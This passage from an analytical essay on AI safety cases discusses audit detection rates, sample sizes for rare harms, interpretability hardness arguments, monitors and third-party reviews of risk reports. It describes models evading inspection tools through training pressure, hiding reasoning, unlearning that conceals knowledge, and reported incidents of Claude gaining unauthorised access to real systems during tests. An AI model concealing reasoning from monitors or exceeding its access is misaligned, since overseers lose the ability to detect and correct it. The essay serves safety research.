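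An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because its value depends on how likely it was to find the mechanism if there was one. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent belief that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and the audit catches such behaviours 80 per cent of the time. Finding nothing lowers the belief to about 2 per cent. That may be useful in a safety case, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent.

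To estimate the 80 per cent, researchers can plant behaviours in models and count how often auditors discover them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing individual neurons before and after finetuning helps an auditor find backdoors and other unwanted behaviours introduced by the finetuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their text descriptions helped automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model. But a detection rate for planted behaviours applies to real ones only if the two look alike to the auditor.

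### Three million clean samples

A rate claim can be true even if harmful inputs exist, as long as they are rare. Suppose each run on a random input does harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3.

For p = 1/1,000,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 3 million clean samples (exactly 2,995,731). Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were one in a million or higher, a sample this large would come out clean at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the rate is lower, which would also depend on what the evaluator believed before the test. If one sample is harmful, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million in total for the same bound.

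The number of samples required doesn't depend on the size of the network, so a trillion-parameter model needs as many as the absolute-value network, although each sample takes more compute. Worst-case hardness isn't an obstacle either, because the evaluator only needs an estimate.

A harm rate of one in a million may still be too high. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests a day would do harm about 1,000 times a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that N uses will cause fewer than one harmful event on average, an evaluator needs about 3N tests with no harmful events. This is infeasible for a catastrophe that must not happen even once in years of use. Mechanistic estimates might eventually bound such low rates with less computation, but so far they mostly work for networks with random weights.

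The calculation also assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as real use, which is false if the model behaves differently when tested or if attackers choose the inputs. It further assumes that the evaluator notices every harmful output. If a monitor catches only half of them, the evaluator needs 6 million samples instead of 3 million. No number of samples will reveal a kind of harm that the monitor never catches.

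Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of sample matters. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

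Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. Claude had little opportunity to do anything similar in most of the larger set, and all four incidents came from tests by a single partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. The incidents were far from independent, so the formula doesn't apply to either sample.

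### The argument from hardness, premise by premise

Presence claims and rate claims largely escape the hardness theorems. Someone could still argue that a serious safety case needs to establish absence, and that interpretability can't do this:

1. The safety case needs an optimal explanation, such as the smallest circuit behind a behaviour.
2. The explanation has to hold on every input.
3. Finding or checking such an explanation is intractable in the worst case.
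4. Trained models are like the worst case.

Premise 3 is well supported, given P ≠ NP. The other premises aren't theorems at all.

Premise 1 is false for most purposes, as it was for weight decompositions. An auditor can use a 200-neuron circuit to predict a dangerous behaviour and switch it off, even if a 150-neuron circuit for the same behaviour exists.

Optimality matters when a safety case relies on a lower bound. Suppose a developer claims that no one can restore a dangerous ability by disabling 50 neurons or fewer. Finding a set of 80 neurons that restores it does not support this claim, because a smaller set might also work. Deciding whether there is a small set whose removal changes the output is NP-complete even for a single input, so ruling out every such set is coNP-complete. The hardness results can therefore apply directly to a safety case that depends on tamper resistance.

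Premise 2 depends on how a developer uses the model. A promise that no input will make the model produce a certain output is a global claim, and existing verifiers are far from supporting such a promise for a language model.

Some guarantees are easy to provide by design. If the software around a model deletes a word from the list of possible outputs, the model can never produce that word. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the weights. Many safety arguments rely on such outside limits, including isolation from the internet. These arguments avoid the complexity of the network, but they need evidence that the limits are in place. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the prompt incorrectly stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access.

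Another way to avoid the global claim is to check the model's internal state on each input as it arrives, which doesn't require knowing what the model would do on any other input. Vaintrob (2025), in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, sketches a version of this for language models. If only a handful of high-level behaviours are active at each word, and lower-level details don't affect them much, checking every word for deception might take very little compute. Vaintrob presents this as a plausible story, not a prediction.

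Someone still has to show that the monitor works. Claiming that it raises an alarm whenever the model deceives would again be a claim about every input, but a safety case could use the monitor's miss rate instead. If the model does harm on one input in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1 per cent of those cases, a harmful output gets through on one input in a million. An evaluator can estimate the 1 per cent from a few hundred or thousand known examples of harm, as long as these resemble the cases that the monitor will encounter. This estimate doesn't require a proof about all inputs or a minimal explanation.

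This leaves the fourth premise, which matters for anyone who does need to establish absence.

### Whether trained models have helpful structure

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks provably contain behaviour that no efficient inspection of their weights can detect. Vaintrob accepts that current and future architectures are expressive enough to implement such behaviour, but argues that there is a big difference between its being possible in principle and its being present in trained systems. On this view, the algorithms that networks learn are special, and in particular not "maximally cryptographic".

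Vaintrob offers an analogy with ordinary software. No method can prove interesting facts about arbitrary programs, yet engineers formally verify real ones, including versions of the Linux kernel. Worst-case impossibility therefore need not matter in practice, but this doesn't establish that trained networks are easy to verify, because engineers usually write verified software in a way that makes the proof easier, and gradient descent includes no such step. Vaintrob also appeals to most safety experts' belief that a much more capable friendly AI with access to the training process could guarantee the safety of a small trained model, but an auditor who has only the finished weights is in a weaker position.

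Some recent evidence suggests that networks are more orderly than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, and warns that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job.

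Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the same thing each time, although from its inputs it appears to have two unrelated functions. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

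These results make it more plausible that an auditor can find and describe mechanisms. They provide much less evidence about whether a global claim is easy to check, because the networks in the hardness proofs also have neurons that are easy to understand. For example, a reader can understand every neuron in the clique network and still be unable to find the smallest circuit, because the difficulty comes from how the neurons combine.

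In a model with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative pole, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent comes to between 40,000 and 80,000 poles. That gap is small for someone who wants to understand how the model usually works, but a claim that something is absent from the model would have to cover all of it.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they doubt that a model with terabytes of weights can have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, a concern that has little to do with running time. They argue that such an explanation would suggest the model could be much simpler and more efficient. A shorter explanation also has to leave something out, often the rare cases where safety problems arise.

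If they are right, a fast algorithm for every NP problem wouldn't help, because there would be no short explanation to find. They support this with a list of disappointing results. One interpretability study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, took months of intensive work to find the components for one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

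Their argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation of one property. A chess program may need gigabytes of weights to play well, but a few lines can explain why it never makes an illegal move, if the surrounding software filters those moves out. A safety case more often needs this second kind of explanation. We don't know whether properties such as honesty have short explanations in a trained model, and the arguments from length and from complexity don't settle the question.

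Other researchers disagree about how reliable interpretability has to become. In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several. If Amodei's goal were met, a safety case could rely largely on a scan that found no problems, whereas on Nanda's view such a scan would add some confidence but the case would still need other support.

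### Training against the inspector

The claim that trained models have helpful structure is about the models that training usually produces. It becomes weaker when the training, or the choice of which model to keep, depends on what an inspector sees.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 training runs produce a model with a harmful mechanism, and an inspection tool catches 95 of them with no false alarms. A developer who discards those 95 keeps 5 harmful models among 9,905, or about 1 in 2,000. Another developer instead trains the 95 further until the tool no longer flags them. If a fifth of them keep the mechanism in a form the tool can't detect, 24 of the 10,000 models are now harmful, nearly five times the first developer's rate, and the tool catches none of them. The tool's 95% detection rate, measured before the extra training, no longer applies to the models the second developer has.

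Hiding from a tool in this way is much easier than hiding from every efficient algorithm. The model only has to be an input on which one particular heuristic fails, which doesn't require cryptographic structure, and the training signal pushes toward such failures. So training may quite easily produce networks that are hard for the methods in use, even if it never produces networks that are hard for all methods. In that case, a tool's performance on ordinary models is poor evidence, and its worst case becomes more relevant.

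Something like this has already happened with the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, cites OpenAI's finding that penalising bad thoughts in this text teaches models to hide them. The finding shows that training pressure can lead to concealment that nobody intended. It doesn't show that training against an activation monitor would fail in the same way, because text is easier to manipulate than activations.

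Unlearning is an example closer to the weights. Developers use it to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and they judge success partly by whether the model still answers questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods that generalised best seemed to work through mechanisms resembling a backdoor. A safety case that treated wrong answers as proof that the knowledge was absent would have been mistaken. However, studying individual neurons helped to reveal how the methods worked, so inspection could still uncover this concealment.

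A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some inspection tools out of training. This is harder than it sounds, because people can optimise against a tool without putting it in the training objective. If they repeatedly change the training data until a supposedly independent tool stops reporting problems, they are selecting for models that pass it. The safety case would need to record how often this happened.

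In the extreme case of deliberate sabotage, an attacker who controls the training can choose a hard instance, so arguments about what gradient descent usually produces don't apply. Anthropic addresses this possibility separately in its risk report, claiming that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Such a claim has to rest largely on evidence about who had access to the training and the weights. Inspecting the finished network can't replace that evidence, at least for the networks that cryptography allows an attacker to build.

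### What laboratories and evaluators relied on in 2026

Published risk arguments claim that risk is low, not that it is strictly absent. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report uses terms such as "unlikely", "low" and "likely to be mitigated" in its claims.

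These are degrees of belief about particular models, not frequencies over inputs. The sampling formula doesn't give them directly, and no hardness theorem contradicts them. With good enough evidence, a person can reasonably think that a network is unlikely to have a certain property, even if proving it for every network is intractable.

The report also distinguishes pervasive misalignment from the context-dependent kind. Pervasive misalignment should show up in many situations, so tests have a fair chance of finding it, and Anthropic calls the unknown severe form very unlikely. For the context-dependent form, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. This weaker claim is consistent with the fact that sampling can miss behaviour that needs a rare trigger. Anthropic's listed limitations include stronger covert capabilities than expected, sudden changes with scale, models that recognise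 tests more often than expected, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find. The list doesn't include computational hardness, which would be most relevant to the last item.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less convinced by some of the reasoning. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks provide a large sample of real use, but this evidence has the same limits as any other sample.

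METR's reviewers were more critical in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

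These reasons concern capabilities, evidence and the sensitivity of tests, not computational complexity. Limited access also constrained the reviewers more immediately than any theorem did, because they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and didn't reach the problem of inspecting the weights. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

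A more basic problem is that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Nobody can determine which complexity class a safety case's claim belongs to until the claim is stated precisely.

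The interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team's main aim had been to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Another is that more incidents need investigating, often by working out what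 a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for production monitors, but doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These reasons come from experience and the needs of current safety work, not from hardness theorems. The difficulty of a complete account might partly reflect computational hardness, but it could equally come from poor tools or from how much a large model has learned.
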